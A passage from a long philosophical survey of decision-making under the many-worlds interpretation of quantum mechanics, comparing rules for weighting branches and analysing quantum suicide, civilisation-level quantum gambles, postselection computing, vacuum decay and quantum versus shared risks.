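Saunders's own count, which compares numbers of branches of equal amplitude, does not have these problems. He modelled it on a method the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used in 1879 for the microscopic states of a gas. There are infinitely many such states, so Boltzmann divided them into cells of equal size and counted the cells. Saunders divides the quantum state in the same way, using amplitude as the measure of size.

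In the standing example, half of the equal branches contain the prize and half contain destruction, so accepting is worth 50. If the winner makes a nine-way measurement, the prize branches become smaller and more numerous. To keep all the branches equal, we must divide the destruction branches just as finely, so the ratio stays at one to one. Counting equal branches always agrees with the Born rule, so adopting this method would not change any choice.

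It might change the reason for a choice. If survival has a weight of 0.01, on Saunders's account there are 99 branches where the agent dies for every branch where the agent wins. He finds it entirely plausible that people ought to care more about what happens in many branches than in few. That would be a simpler reason to value branches by their weight than ten axioms provide.

The obvious objection is that Saunders assumes what he needs to show, since someone who doubts that weight matters will also doubt that branches of equal amplitude matter equally. Saunders partly accepts this objection and relies on Deutsch's symmetry argument to answer it. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) calls his rule a step in the right direction, but not enough to reduce probability to something more basic.

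In another of Kent's simulated worlds, the simulators write a number in the sky of each copy purely as decoration, and nobody has a reason to act on it. In a further example, they run three copies of a world with one outcome and one copy of a world with another, so the inhabitants arguably have a reason to care three times as much about the first outcome. Saunders thinks branch weights are like the number of copies, while critics suspect they are like the numbers in the sky. Weights are at least not mere decoration, because amplitudes determine how parts of the quantum state interfere and therefore which branches exist.

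### Albert's fatness rule

The philosopher David Albert proposed, as a counterexample, a deliberately silly rule that doesn't require counting branches. It multiplies each branch's weight by the agent's body mass there, on the grounds that there is more of the agent in branches where the agent is fatter. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring* uses his rule to show that Wallace could not establish the Born rule just by ruling out branch counting, because other rules would remain.

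Wallace replied that the rule puts agents in conflict with their own successors. An agent who follows it wants successors in good branches to gain weight and successors in bad branches to lose it, but doesn't care about dieting as such. The successors have no reason to cooperate, so the agent would have a motive to hire minders to control what they eat.

In the standing example, a destroyed agent has no mass, so the fatness rule gives all the agent's concern to the winner. Accepting is then worth 100, however small the weight of survival. The survivors' average gives the same answer, but nobody would seriously offer body mass as a reason to ignore death.

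### Price and the successors who lose

The philosopher Price (2008) raises a more serious challenge in *Decisions, Decisions*. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to replace it with a reversed copy of his left leg. The operation has small risks, but it seems reasonable to agree. He then learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave a legless twin to wake up in another ward. Price is much less happy about this than about a risk to himself, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight doesn't help.

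In a single world, a patient who comes out of an operation well has no reason to feel sorry for the version who might have come out badly, because that version doesn't exist. Before the operation, being very confident that a bad outcome won't happen is close to believing that it won't. In many worlds, a low branch weight isn't reassuring in the same way, because somebody still suffers the bad outcome. Papineau had pointed out that nobody can fully justify acting on probabilities in a single world either, and *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) agrees that the nature of objective probability is still disputed. Price replies that guiding decisions under uncertainty is what probabilities are for, and that an Everettian has to explain why a number attached to something certain to happen should guide decisions in the same way.

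Price thinks that a believer in many worlds is choosing on behalf of a group, and that people don't usually judge a group's welfare just by adding up its members' welfare. Many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, although the unequal shares would make no child worse off. Greaves objected that the members of an ordinary group are different people, whereas all of an agent's successors are the agent. Price answered that decision theory concerns whatever a person cares about now, which can include a future they won't live to see.

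He suggested several principles that such an agent might find attractive. One is to avoid pushing any successor below a certain level to give others modest gains. Another is to play lotteries, since most successors lose very little and one is certain to win the jackpot. He also mentions trading quantity for quality, as in quantum Russian roulette. The first principle counts against the standing gamble and the last counts in its favour, so thinking of successors as a group does not settle whether to take it.

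Wallace replied that an agent can express most of this concern through utilities. Suppose that learning about many worlds leads an agent to lower the utility of destruction from 0 to −200. At a survival weight of 0.9, accepting is then worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70

and the agent declines, whereas with the original utilities it would be worth 90. This agent accepts only if survival has a weight of more than about 0.93. Wallace sees nothing irrational in making such a change, although he isn't inclined to make it himself.

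That reply doesn't help if no benefit, however large, could justify the harm. Kent turned this stricter view into a rule, which he named after Price and the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society. The agent chooses the option whose worst branch is best. The worst branch is worth 0 if the agent accepts the standing gamble and 80 if it declines, so it declines, and would still decline if destruction had a weight of one in a trillion. Wallace objected that the rule violates continuity, but conceded that his proof uses continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities and that a mathematician could extend the Born rule to allow them.

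### Wanting more than one outcome

At a seminar in 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a student who prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in half of the branches and history in the other half. Tim Maudlin used a similar example in his 2014 review of Wallace's book. According to *Maudlin on Wallace on the Problem of Probability* (2015), a seminar summary, Maudlin objected that Wallace defines each reward as belonging to a single branch, so an agent cannot value a combination of outcomes across branches.

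Vaidman supports the idea enthusiastically. Tappenden (2023), in *Set Theory and Many Worlds*, describes Vaidman's World Splitter, a device people can use from a smartphone to choose between up to six plans by quantum measurement. Vaidman promotes it with the line "Why choose one, when you can do it all (AT ONCE!)". Tappenden points out that six successors who see different numbers cannot all be the same observer as the person who pressed the button, so Vaidman needs an account of personal identity to justify saying that "you" will do it all.

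Wallace asked what would stop the successor who gets history from switching to physics, since switching would not harm the one already studying physics. If the successor would switch, the agent's earlier and later preferences conflict. If the successor would not switch, it must value history more when a measurement has assigned it, so "history after the measurement" is a different reward with a higher utility, and the Born rule still applies. Similarly, a student in a single world might be happier with history after tossing a coin for it.

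Kent defends the conflict, saying he can consistently want the world to contain future versions of him as a king and as a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. He also thinks people's values change so much over time, partly because of their own choices, that they only ever approximately agree with their future selves. A more practical doubt, from the seminar summary, is that someone who kept paying for such measurements would experience only one outcome each time and might decide the measurements were a waste of money.

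To apply this preference to the standing gamble, let v be the extra utility that the agent gets from having both outcomes. Accepting is worth 50 + v, so the agent accepts only if v is more than 30. But one of the two outcomes is death, and someone can want both a life in physics and a life in history without being at all attracted to a mixture of a prize and their own destruction.

Maudlin has also suggested in seminars that any ranking of options is acceptable as long as it isn't circular. Wallace answered that rational choice also requires consistency over time, even in a deterministic world with no branching. On Maudlin's view, neither accepting nor declining the standing gamble would be irrational, but that gives nobody a reason to accept it.

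### Caring about the best branch

Kent describes a "future self elitist", who wants the best possible version of themselves to exist somewhere and cares little about the others. This agent judges each option by its best branch. The best branch of the standing gamble is worth 100, so the agent accepts the gamble, whatever the weight of survival.

This is more extreme than counting only survivors. Suppose a gamble gives 100 in branches with a weight of 0.01, an outcome worth 10 in branches with a weight of 0.49, and destruction in the rest. The survivors' average is

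(0.01 × 100 + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5 = 11.8

so an agent with survivor-only values would much rather have the safe 80. The elitist still accepts, because one successor somewhere gets 100.

A related agent might only want at least one branch to reach a certain standard. If the standard is 90, only accepting meets it. If it is 80, both options meet it, so the agent has no preference. Such values are weight-insensitive because they depend on whether some branch turns out well, not on its weight.

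Such values give much less guidance in the real world than in a simple example. Essentially every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch, so an agent who declines the gamble will still have successors somewhere who get the prize through some freak event. An agent who only wants that to happen in some branch therefore has no reason to risk anything. The elitist faces a tie, because both options have a best branch worth 100. Kent's elitist still accepts, but only because it breaks ties in favour of the option that gives the best outcome more weight.

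The worst-branch rule has the same problem. Something terrible happens in some branch whether a person crosses the road or stays in bed, so the worst branches of nearly all options are equally bad. Under Kent's rule, the agent then compares the weight of the worst outcome under each option. An agent who began by thinking that no weight could make a terrible outcome acceptable would end up making nearly every decision by weight.

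### The rules compared

Kent also considers judging an option by its median outcome, the one at the halfway point of the total weight when branches are ranked from worst to best. In the standing gamble, destruction takes up the lower half, and on Kent's definition the median is 0. If survival had a weight of 0.51, the median would be 100. The agent would then accept the gamble, while someone with weight-respecting values would refuse it until survival's weight reached 0.8.

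Median values also depend on how the agent groups decisions. Kent's example is a person paid by the second to stay somewhere with a small risk of death, for whom each second can look worthwhile even if a whole hour does not. With a survival weight of 0.9 per round, the agent would accept every round separately but refuse seven rounds together, because the weight of surviving all seven is only about 0.48.

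The table applies the rules to the standing example in its simple form, where declining gives exactly 80 in every branch.

| Rule | Value of accepting | Choice | Weight of survival needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born rule, or Saunders's count | 50 | Decline | More than 0.8 |
| Counting two branches | 50 | Decline | Never accepts below 1 |
| Counting after the winner splits into nine | 90 | Accept | Any above 0 |
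| Albert's fatness rule | 100 | Accept | Any above 0 |
| Born rule with destruction at −200 | −50 | Decline | More than about 0.93 |
| Worst branch | 0 | Decline | Never accepts below 1 |
| Median branch | 0 | Decline | More than 0.5 |
| Variety, worth an extra v | 50 + v | Accept if v is more than 30 | Depends on v |
| Best branch | 100 | Accept | Any above 0 |
| Some branch worth at least 90 | Meets the standard | Accept | Any above 0 |

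Departing from the Born rule can make an agent either more or less cautious. At a survival weight of 0.99, someone who believes in collapse would accept the gamble at a value of 99. An agent who cares most about the worst branch would still refuse, and so would one who gives the two branches equal weight. Doubts about Wallace's axioms therefore don't justify taking the gamble. An agent who wanted one successor to do extremely well would have a reason to take it, but few people want that.

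Kent thinks it is dogmatic to call any of these rules irrational. Parents can sensibly divide their estate among their children equally or according to need, and he doubts that mathematics could identify one correct way to care about many future selves. But he doesn't recommend gambling. He concludes that if rationality permits so many rules, many worlds cannot explain why experiments confirm the Born rule, and he counts this against the theory.

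Someone could try to keep the theory by using weights to assess evidence and a different rule to make choices. Kent's distinction between how much a branch matters and how likely people are to find themselves in it allows this. They would then believe they will almost certainly find themselves in a high-weight branch, but choose as if only the best branch mattered.

### Tiny weights and enormous stakes

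Kent also argues that the Born rule is harder to use than its defenders admit. Suppose a bet has small stakes in nearly all of the weight, but also creates a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰. That branch contributes

10⁻²⁵ × (−10³⁰) = −100,000

to the total, which overwhelms everything else. An agent would have to examine extremely unlikely-looking branches very carefully before making even a minor choice.

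The sum may not have a value at all. In another of Kent's examples, there is a branch of weight 2⁻ⁿ and utility −3ⁿ for every whole number n from some starting point onwards. Each branch contributes

2⁻ⁿ × (−3ⁿ) = −(3/2)ⁿ

The utilities grow faster than the weights shrink, so each contribution is larger than the one before and the total has no limit. The sum diverges even if the series begins at n = 100, when all of its branches together have a weight of less than 10⁻²⁹. If both accepting and declining have such branches, the rule gives no way to compare the two options.

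Someone who believes in a single world has the same problem. Replacing the weights with probabilities leaves the sums unchanged, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that a game with rapidly growing payoffs can have an infinite expected value. Under expected utility theory, neither this person nor an Everettian can ignore the disaster, though the first can say it will almost certainly never happen while the Everettian has to accept that it happens somewhere. Both can avoid the problem by putting upper and lower limits on their utilities, or by using the median, which hardly changes with the addition of a branch of tiny weight.

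Kent's objection therefore gives no reason to treat quantum gambles differently from ordinary ones. But it weakens the claim that the Born rule is practical and its rivals are not, since real agents have to ignore branches below some weight and hope that including them would not have changed the answer.

The standing example avoids the difficulty because all its utilities lie between 0 and 100, so branches with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ could change the value of an option by at most 10⁻²³. Limits like these are reasonable for an individual's choices. A utility of −10³⁰ would mean refusing a benefit worth 1 unit to avoid a risk of one in 10²⁹, and people accept far greater risks of death to make a short car journey. The right limit is less clear when the stakes go beyond one person. Kent notes that there seems to be no general agreement on how large a negative utility to give the destruction of the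 Earth.

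## From 2008: gambles that would end a civilisation

Papineau remarked that a theory would be little comfort if it implied there was no danger in actions that would probably destroy all sentient life. Valuing only the branches with survivors has the same implication, since a gamble that leaves nobody alive in branches with half of the total weight then seems to involve no loss.

A gamble that kills everyone at the same moment leaves nobody to grieve, which removes the first objection most people raise to quantum suicide. But there are other reasons to care about people's lives. Turchin imagines a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment and considers a lottery that pays her in a tenth of the branches and kills her in the rest. In the losing branches, which carry 90% of the weight, her child would have neither the treatment nor a mother. If the lottery killed the child too in those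 branches, no orphan would suffer, but the mother would be unlikely to consider her problem solved. Even under O'Brien's narrower form of survivor-only values, which covers only value that comes from a person's own experience, she could count the child's death as a loss.

On weight-respecting values, the loss is far larger than in a private gamble because later generations are also at stake. Suppose a civilisation faces the standing gamble. The outcomes worth 80 and 100 describe the lives of people alive today, and wherever they survive, their descendants add a further value F. Destruction is still worth 0. If survival has a weight of w, declining is worth 80 + F and accepting is worth w(100 + F), so the civilisation should accept only if

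w > (80 + F) / (100 + F)

With no descendants, the threshold is still 0.8. It rises to about 0.982 if F is 1,000 and to 0.998 if F is 10,000, because descendants add F only where people survive. The survivors' average is 100 + F at any weight above zero, which is always more than 80 + F.

### From sixteen players to everyone

*Quantum Russian Roulette* (Szegedy, 2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described a lottery for 16 people who have no families or close friends. Each pays $50,000 and goes to sleep. One player, chosen by four quantum coin tosses, wakes up with all the money, and the other 15 die in their sleep. Szegedy argued that each player would experience only waking up $750,000 richer, and asked readers for moral or logical reasons not to play.

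*MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to Szegedy's post, traces the game's appeal to the intuition that a person's experience follows one unbroken path into the future. If exactly one successor must be "really me", and the path can't end, then it has to lead to the prize, and the successors who die are only copies. But nothing in the physics picks out one successor as the real one. A commenter on Szegedy's post added that even if the theory behind the game is right, the game creates no value. It only redistributes value among a player's future selves, in a way most people would consider unjust. If the theory is wrong, the player has taken a 15 in 16 chance of death.

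Szegedy replied that he had implicitly given a high negative utility to certain death, meaning death in every branch. On that view, the game is acceptable because each player survives in some branch. This is close to a weight-insensitive value, and it gives nobody a positive reason to play, since someone who doesn't play also survives in some branch.

Another commenter asked what would happen if everybody played. Fifteen of every sixteen players would die in every branch, so the winners would wake up in a society with a sixteenth of its former population. Many would want to retire, so production would fall and their money would buy little. Turchin makes the same objection to any private lottery of this kind, arguing that if the practice spread, each player would soon be living in an empty world.

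Paul Almond had already proposed a way round this in a 2008 essay, "Civilization-Level Quantum Suicide". As Turchin describes the proposal, a whole civilisation gambles together in the hope of getting an outcome it needs. Everyone survives or dies together in each branch, so no survivors have to live in a ruined society. Almond thought quantum suicide could in principle be a "universal problem solver", with people surviving only where some chosen condition holds. His website is now offline, but Reducing Suffering links to archived copies of most of his work.

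He also suggested that the idea might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. Civilisations that gambled in this way would be missing from most branches. Turchin doubts this because all civilisations would have to make the same choice, and many would presumably see the danger.

Almond's version solves the problem of the empty world only by killing everyone who would otherwise have to live in it. Unlike Szegedy's game, in which players risk only their own lives, it also risks the lives of people who would never agree to take part.

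### Finding oneself in a group that survives

Turchin also asks what someone certain to survive should expect in a disaster that threatens many people. Whatever destroys a submerged submarine will probably kill the whole crew, so a sailor who is sure to find themselves alive should expect to find the others alive too. Turchin extends this to nuclear war, suggesting that someone who stayed near a likely target would be less likely to observe a war, and that people could use this as a kind of protection.

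But moving near the target changes only what that person will live to see. The branches with a war have the same weight as before, so people who live elsewhere are no safer, and the person who moved now dies in more of those branches.

In a pandemic or an asteroid impact, each person may live or die separately, so there may be branches with a single survivor. Someone certain of surviving might then expect to end up alone. In 2018 Phil Torres, a researcher on threats to human survival, asked whether there must also be a branch in which all of civilisation escapes every danger and spreads through space. Turchin thinks that, if so, such branches would outnumber those with a single survivor. He calls this "Plan D". Plans A to C are preventing disasters, building refuges and leaving traces of humanity behind.

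Plan D is not much of a plan, because it would succeed in some branch even if nobody did anything. The weight of the branches in which civilisation survives still depends on prevention and refuges.

### Keeping only the right answers

A universal problem solver would be most useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a logical formula with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible settings. Each extra variable doubles the time needed to search them all, but checking whether one setting makes the formula true is quick.

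*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) describes how the solver would work in principle. A device picks values for the formula's variables at random, and the user survives only if those values satisfy the formula. If the formula has a solution, every surviving user sees one. If it has none, no user would survive, so Aaronson has the device do nothing with probability 2⁻²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. For 20 variables, a single solution has a weight of about one in a million, and the do-nothing outcome about one in a trillion. A user who finds that the device did nothing can therefore conclude that the formula almost certainly has no solution.

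Aaronson calls this "anthropic computing", meaning any computation whose output can affect whether the user exists. Computer scientists can study its power harmlessly through postselection, which means discarding every run of a computation in which a chosen event does not occur. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with this ability could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. One of the hardest of these is to decide whether a majority of the possible settings of a formula's variables make it true, rather than just to find one that does. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* (2006) gives an example of a problem that computer scientists believe lies outside PP, and so is too hard to solve efficiently even with postselection: deciding whether one player has a winning strategy in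 Go on a board of any size.

Aaronson was partly trying to understand why quantum mechanics has the rules it does, not recommending a way to get answers. He showed that if probabilities came from a power of an amplitude's magnitude other than its square, quantum computers could imitate postselection and solve these very hard problems. Anyone who finds that much computing power implausible can take this as part of an explanation of the Born rule.

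An agent with survivor-only values treats postselection as if it had no downside. But destroying the branches where a guess is wrong does not make a correct guess more likely. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, a random guess finds it in branches with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The weight is the same if the device destroys nothing after a wrong guess, and people in the other branches can then try again.

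### When destruction is incomplete

The argument for a civilisation-level gamble also assumes that destruction never fails. Let w be the weight of the branches with the desired outcome. In the remaining weight, 1 − w, the device is supposed to destroy everyone, but in a fraction e of those cases it fails and leaves a ruined world with survivors. The surviving weight is then w + e(1 − w), and the ruined share of it is

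e(1 − w) / (w + e(1 − w))

The result depends heavily on how likely the desired outcome was to begin with:

| Fraction of failures, e | Ruined share if w = 0.5 | Ruined share if w = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

A reliable device leaves few ruined survivors in an even gamble, but in a long shot its failures can easily outnumber the successes. If ruin is worth 5 and the desired outcome is worth 100, the survivors' average exceeds the safe 80 only if fewer than about 21% of them are ruined. When w is one in a million, the device must fail less than about once in 3.75 million attempts. Nobody could test such a device properly in advance, because the faults that matter would be extremely rare. For the computing scheme's formula with 100 variables, e would have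 to be even smaller, below about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

The objection is weaker at w = 0.5, where an agent using survivor-only values would take the gamble even if one in four of the intended destructions failed. It is stronger if ruin is worse than death. If ruin is worth −1,000, the agent would refuse an even gamble once more than about 1.9% of the intended destructions failed.

Commenters on the reply post disagreed about how to do this calculation for Szegedy's game. One used the formula and compared winners with injured losers after everything had happened. By this method, if the device fails once in 100 attempts, the injured have about 13% of a player's surviving weight. Another argued that once a player has lost, the few branches where they survive injured should take over the whole share of the branches where they die. The player then has a 15 in 16 chance of waking up injured, however rarely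 the device fails.

Both methods leave out branches without survivors, but the first rescales the rest at the end, while the second rescales after each step. A civilisation using the second method should expect ruin with a probability of 1 − w as long as any failure is possible, so an even gamble has a value of 52.5 and the safe option is better. A believer in survivor-only values therefore has to say when to rescale, because the idea of counting only survivors doesn't determine this.

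Most real threats to civilisation would fall far short of complete destruction. Turchin rejects the idea that many worlds explains why humanity has not observed a nuclear war, because such a war would most likely leave some survivors. If war and peace had equal weight, and 90% of the branches with a war contained survivors, ruined worlds would make up about 47% of the total weight of branches with anyone alive, so people would have no special reason to expect peace.

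He also points out that a civilisation which bets on a very unlikely outcome has to consider unlikely ways of surviving the loss. The civilisation might, for example, turn out to be a simulation run by a hostile civilisation. Nobody can reliably estimate the weight of such possibilities, but even a small weight could be comparable to a success's weight of one in a million.

### Vacuum decay

The closest thing to perfect destruction in known physics would be vacuum decay. Physicists have recognised since at least the 1970s that our region of space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable but does not have the lowest possible energy, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that, if so, a random quantum fluctuation could create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum at any time. However, our vacuum appears to be stable over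 extremely long periods.

The bubble would expand at the speed of light, so it would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds and no warning could arrive before it. Nobody would survive injured or learn of anyone else's death, so e would be practically zero.

The lack of warning matters because visible danger gives anyone who is certain of surviving conflicting expectations. A commenter on the reply post imagined a quantum event with an even chance of starting a slow but inescapable disaster at 8:00. If it starts, the people involved can see it by 8:03 and are dead before 8:15. Someone who is certain of surviving expects to be safe at 8:15. They also expect a 50% chance of seeing the disaster at 8:03, even though nobody who sees it will be alive at 8:15, barring a freak rescue. Vacuum decay avoids this conflict because nobody could ever notice that they were in the wrong branch.

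Even so, vacuum decay may not avoid the problem completely. O'Brien considers a bubble that formed five billion light years away and is about to arrive. If branching happens everywhere at once, people on Earth are already in a doomed branch without knowing it, so they can be uncertain which branch they are in and have an ordinary reason for fear. If branching spreads no faster than light, they have not yet branched. Carroll thinks there is no fact about which description is right, but O'Brien's argument depends on branching spreading no faster than light.

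### The society that kept its reactors running

O'Brien uses vacuum decay in a story about a future society that depends on cheap, clean nuclear fusion. After the reactors have run for more than 20 years, physicists complete a theory that passes every test. It implies that the reactors constantly create bubbles of lower-energy vacuum, and that everyone should expect to die within five minutes. Some people argue that the theory must be wrong, but nobody finds a better one. Scientists conclude that many worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying civilisation for decades in branches with almost all of the weight.

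At first, people who think that branches without survivors count are terrified. They agree that the reactors must stop, but an immediate shutdown would cause economic collapse, famine and war. Some want to stop at once. Others propose a gradual phase-out, which O'Brien calls inconsistent, since even those consequences would be better than almost certain destruction. Most of the public doesn't believe the scientists. Years pass, nobody acts and the fear fades. A new generation grows up expecting to survive, and those who still worry come to seem like fanatics.

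O'Brien designed the story to remove distractions from the usual thought experiment. In it, the danger is a side effect of something useful, nobody is left to grieve, death is instant and many worlds is no longer in doubt. He argues that people could not sustain constant terror and would eventually find survivor-only values easier to live with. He regards this as more than a bias because, if no fact settles which values are rational, he thinks a stable attitude people can live with is a reasonable one to adopt.

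The residents' calm has another explanation, however. Suppose the theory implies that the reactors destroy half of the remaining weight every five minutes, and a resident initially gives a one in a billion chance that it is wrong about this. If the theory is right, less than a billionth of the weight survives 30 halvings, so after surviving for two and a half hours, the resident should think an error about as likely as not. After five hours, the odds in favour of an error would be about a billion to one, and the residents have survived for 20 years. If they learn from evidence in the ordinary way, they should be almost certain that the reactors are harmless. They would then have good reason to feel calm and leave the reactors on, even if they cared about every branch in proportion to its weight.

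The story rules this out by having its scientists accept that survival was certain in some branch and so isn't evidence against the theory. But a reader who imagines feeling safe in that society may be treating survival as evidence anyway, rather than adopting survivor-only values.

If the residents somehow knew that the theory was true, their choice would depend on their values. Suppose life with the reactors is worth 100 and life after a disastrous shutdown is worth only 10. Another hour of operation would leave 1/4,096 of the current weight, so on weight-respecting values the future beyond that hour would be worth at most about 0.02. Shutting down immediately would be about 400 times better. Survivor-only values would favour leaving the reactors on, because 100 is more than 10, and the residents' feelings don't change either calculation.

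O'Brien writes that the relaxed view prevails in the story for economic, social and psychological reasons, "not by having a better argument". People who live below a volcano can also lose their fear after enough years without an eruption.

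## From 2013: quantum risks compared with risks that all branches share

Civilisation-level lotteries and O'Brien's reactors kill everyone in some branches and spare everyone in others. A danger that depends only on a digit of pi has the same outcome in every branch. Someone who doesn't know the digit can give this shared risk the same probability as a quantum risk and still wonder whether the two are equally bad.

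### Two triggers for one bomb

In *Quantum versus logical bombs*, Armstrong (2013) imagined a bomb that will painlessly end all life unless the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is zero. Nobody knows that digit, so the chance of survival is one in ten. For €5, someone can replace the trigger with a quantum one, which stops the bomb in branches that together have a tenth of the total weight.

If measurements cause collapse, the two triggers are equally dangerous and the €5 is wasted. If many worlds is true, the quantum trigger guarantees survivors in some branches, while the digit of pi will probably leave no survivors in any branch. A strict total utilitarian, who values a future in proportion to its total welfare, would still refuse to pay, because certain survival in branches with a tenth of the total weight is worth the same to them as a one in ten chance of survival in all branches. Armstrong thought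 that most people would pay, if only because they were not quite sure they were total utilitarians. He had no survey to support this, and a commenter asked which people he meant.

He then asked whether the same people would switch if the quantum trigger saved only a twentieth of the weight, or one part in 10,000. Anyone who keeps agreeing ends up accepting the quantum suicide argument, so people who want to reject it need a reason to stop agreeing at some point.

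Dai (2019), in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, described a similar choice at better odds. A powerful being appears in every branch that contains some version of you and offers two options, each with a 10% risk. Under the first, it destroys the universe if the trillionth digit of pi equals that of the constant e. Under the second, it does so if a quantum device picks 0 as a random digit. Dai preferred the quantum device because it cannot wipe out every branch, and asked how much extra risk a person should accept in exchange for the quantum option.

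Dai also sorted real dangers into the two kinds. The shared risks were that making AI safe requires solving metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to do it), that it requires very difficult global coordination, and that dangerous synthetic biology is easy. If any of these is true, it is presumably true in all branches. The quantum risks were nuclear war, natural pandemics, asteroid strikes, and failing for accidental reasons to coordinate on AI when the coordination needed was not very hard.

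Whether branches share a risk depends on when they separated. An asteroid already on course to hit the Earth next year will hit it in nearly every branch that separates from ours today, though its orbit might have been different in branches that separated long ago. For anyone deciding now, the asteroid is close to a shared risk.

### Diminishing returns

Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested that someone might pay the €5 because the value of survival may not be proportional to the weight that survives. Saving the first tenth of that weight could matter more than saving any later tenth, just as the first $1,000 matters more to a poor person than the next $1,000.

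To put this into numbers, let x be the share of the weight that survives and let f(x) be its value, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Take the square root as an example, so that f(x) = √x. A shared risk of 10% leaves everything or nothing, and is worth

0.9 × √1 + 0.1 × √0 = 0.9

A quantum risk of 10% leaves nine-tenths of the weight for certain, and is worth

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

The agent prefers the quantum risk. To answer Dai's question, let q be the quantum risk that is exactly as bad as the shared one:

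√(1 − q) = 0.9, so q = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

This agent would accept a quantum risk of up to 19% to avoid a shared risk of 10%. The function also limits which switches Armstrong's agent will accept. Keeping the trigger that depends on the digit of pi is worth 0.1. Leaving aside the €5, switching is therefore worthwhile only if √x is more than 0.1, which means the quantum trigger must save more than a hundredth of the weight.

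Other functions give very different answers:

| How value depends on surviving weight | Quantum risk as bad as a 10% shared risk | Least weight the quantum trigger must save in Armstrong's case |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Square root | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| Fourth root | 34% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tenth root | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Rises steadily to 1% of the weight, then stays flat | 99.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
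| Any survival is enough | None below 100% | Any above 0 |

Physics does not determine which row to use. One commenter accepted diminishing returns within a single universe but was less sure that they apply across branches, because people compare possible universes every day and almost never compare whole sets of branches.

Another commenter found it alarming that an ethical choice could depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics, and argued that two theories with the same predictions should never lead to different decisions. The reply was that people can reasonably care about a colony ship after it has travelled too far away for anyone at home to observe it. But someone who cares about other branches also has to allow that they may not exist. If there is only one world, a quantum risk of 10% is just a 10% chance of losing everything. An agent who uses the square root but gives many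 worlds only a 50% chance should therefore accept a quantum risk of up to about 13%, not 19%, in place of a shared risk of 10%.

### Purely quantum gambles

When every risk is quantum and the agent knows the weights, applying diminishing returns to the weighted sum doesn't change the agent's choice. Each option has one definite total, and any function that always rises keeps the larger total larger. In the standing example, the square roots of the two weighted sums, 80 and 50, are about 8.9 and 7.1, so the agent still declines. Diminishing returns matter only when the agent is unsure what the total will be, as when it depends on an unknown digit of pi.

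This assumes that the figures of 80 and 100 come from the agent's preferences between quantum gambles, as they do in Wallace's proof. The agent then requires better odds when the risk is shared. If survival depended on pi, it would want a chance of at least √0.8, or about 89%, before giving up the safe outcome. Suppose instead that the agent arrived at 80 by thinking about shared risks, or about dangers in a single world. On the quantum scale the safe outcome is then worth only 0.8² × 100 = 64, so the agent accepts a quantum gamble once survival has a weight of more than 0.64. With the fourth root the threshold falls to about 0.41, and the agent accepts the standing gamble. Someone whose figures already reflect their attitude to ordinary risk can therefore end up accepting a quantum gamble because they rescaled those figures afterwards.

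But if the function stops rising at, say, 1% of the weight, the agent sees no loss when a gamble destroys the other 99%. Any benefit to the survivors, even €5, would then be a reason to accept. This is a milder version of caring only whether some branch turns out well.

A function that rises extremely slowly has almost the same effect when a choice involves both kinds of risk. If value is the hundredth root of the surviving weight, keeping 1% of the weight is worth about 0.955, while a 5% shared risk of losing everything is worth 0.95. The agent would therefore rather destroy 99% of the weight for certain than take the shared risk. Between two quantum gambles, it would still choose the one that leaves more surviving weight.

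One commenter proposed saving most of the €5 by using a quantum device to decide whether to pay, so that the agent switches triggers in only 1% of the weight. Some branch then survives whatever the digit is, which would satisfy someone who cares only that there are survivors. But if the digit is not zero, only a thousandth of the weight survives. Valued by the square root of the surviving weight, the plan is worth about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for paying everywhere.

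### Branches that are safe anyway

Several commenters objected that Armstrong's shared bomb would not destroy every branch. In some branches, nobody built the machine, or its builder chose a different digit. A quantum event could also flip a bit in the computer and make it miscalculate. An agent who only wants some branch to survive would then have no reason to pay for the other trigger. Under the square-root rule, a computer error with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ adds only 10⁻¹⁵ to the value, so it can be ignored, but branches without the machine could have a lot of weight.

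They weaken the case for the quantum trigger because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost a straight line. Suppose a danger threatens only part of the weight and the rest is safe. The quantum risk that is as bad as a 10% shared risk, by the square root, is then:

| Share of the weight in danger | Equally bad quantum risk |
|---|---|
| All of it | 19% |
| Half | 11.5% |
| A thousandth | 10.002% |

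Dai avoids the problem by having the being appear in every branch with a version of the chooser, but real dangers need not occur in every such branch. Today's branches presumably hold only a tiny fraction of the weight that existed when life on Earth began. If the agent also counts the rest of that weight, and much of it contains flourishing life, diminishing returns make almost no difference.

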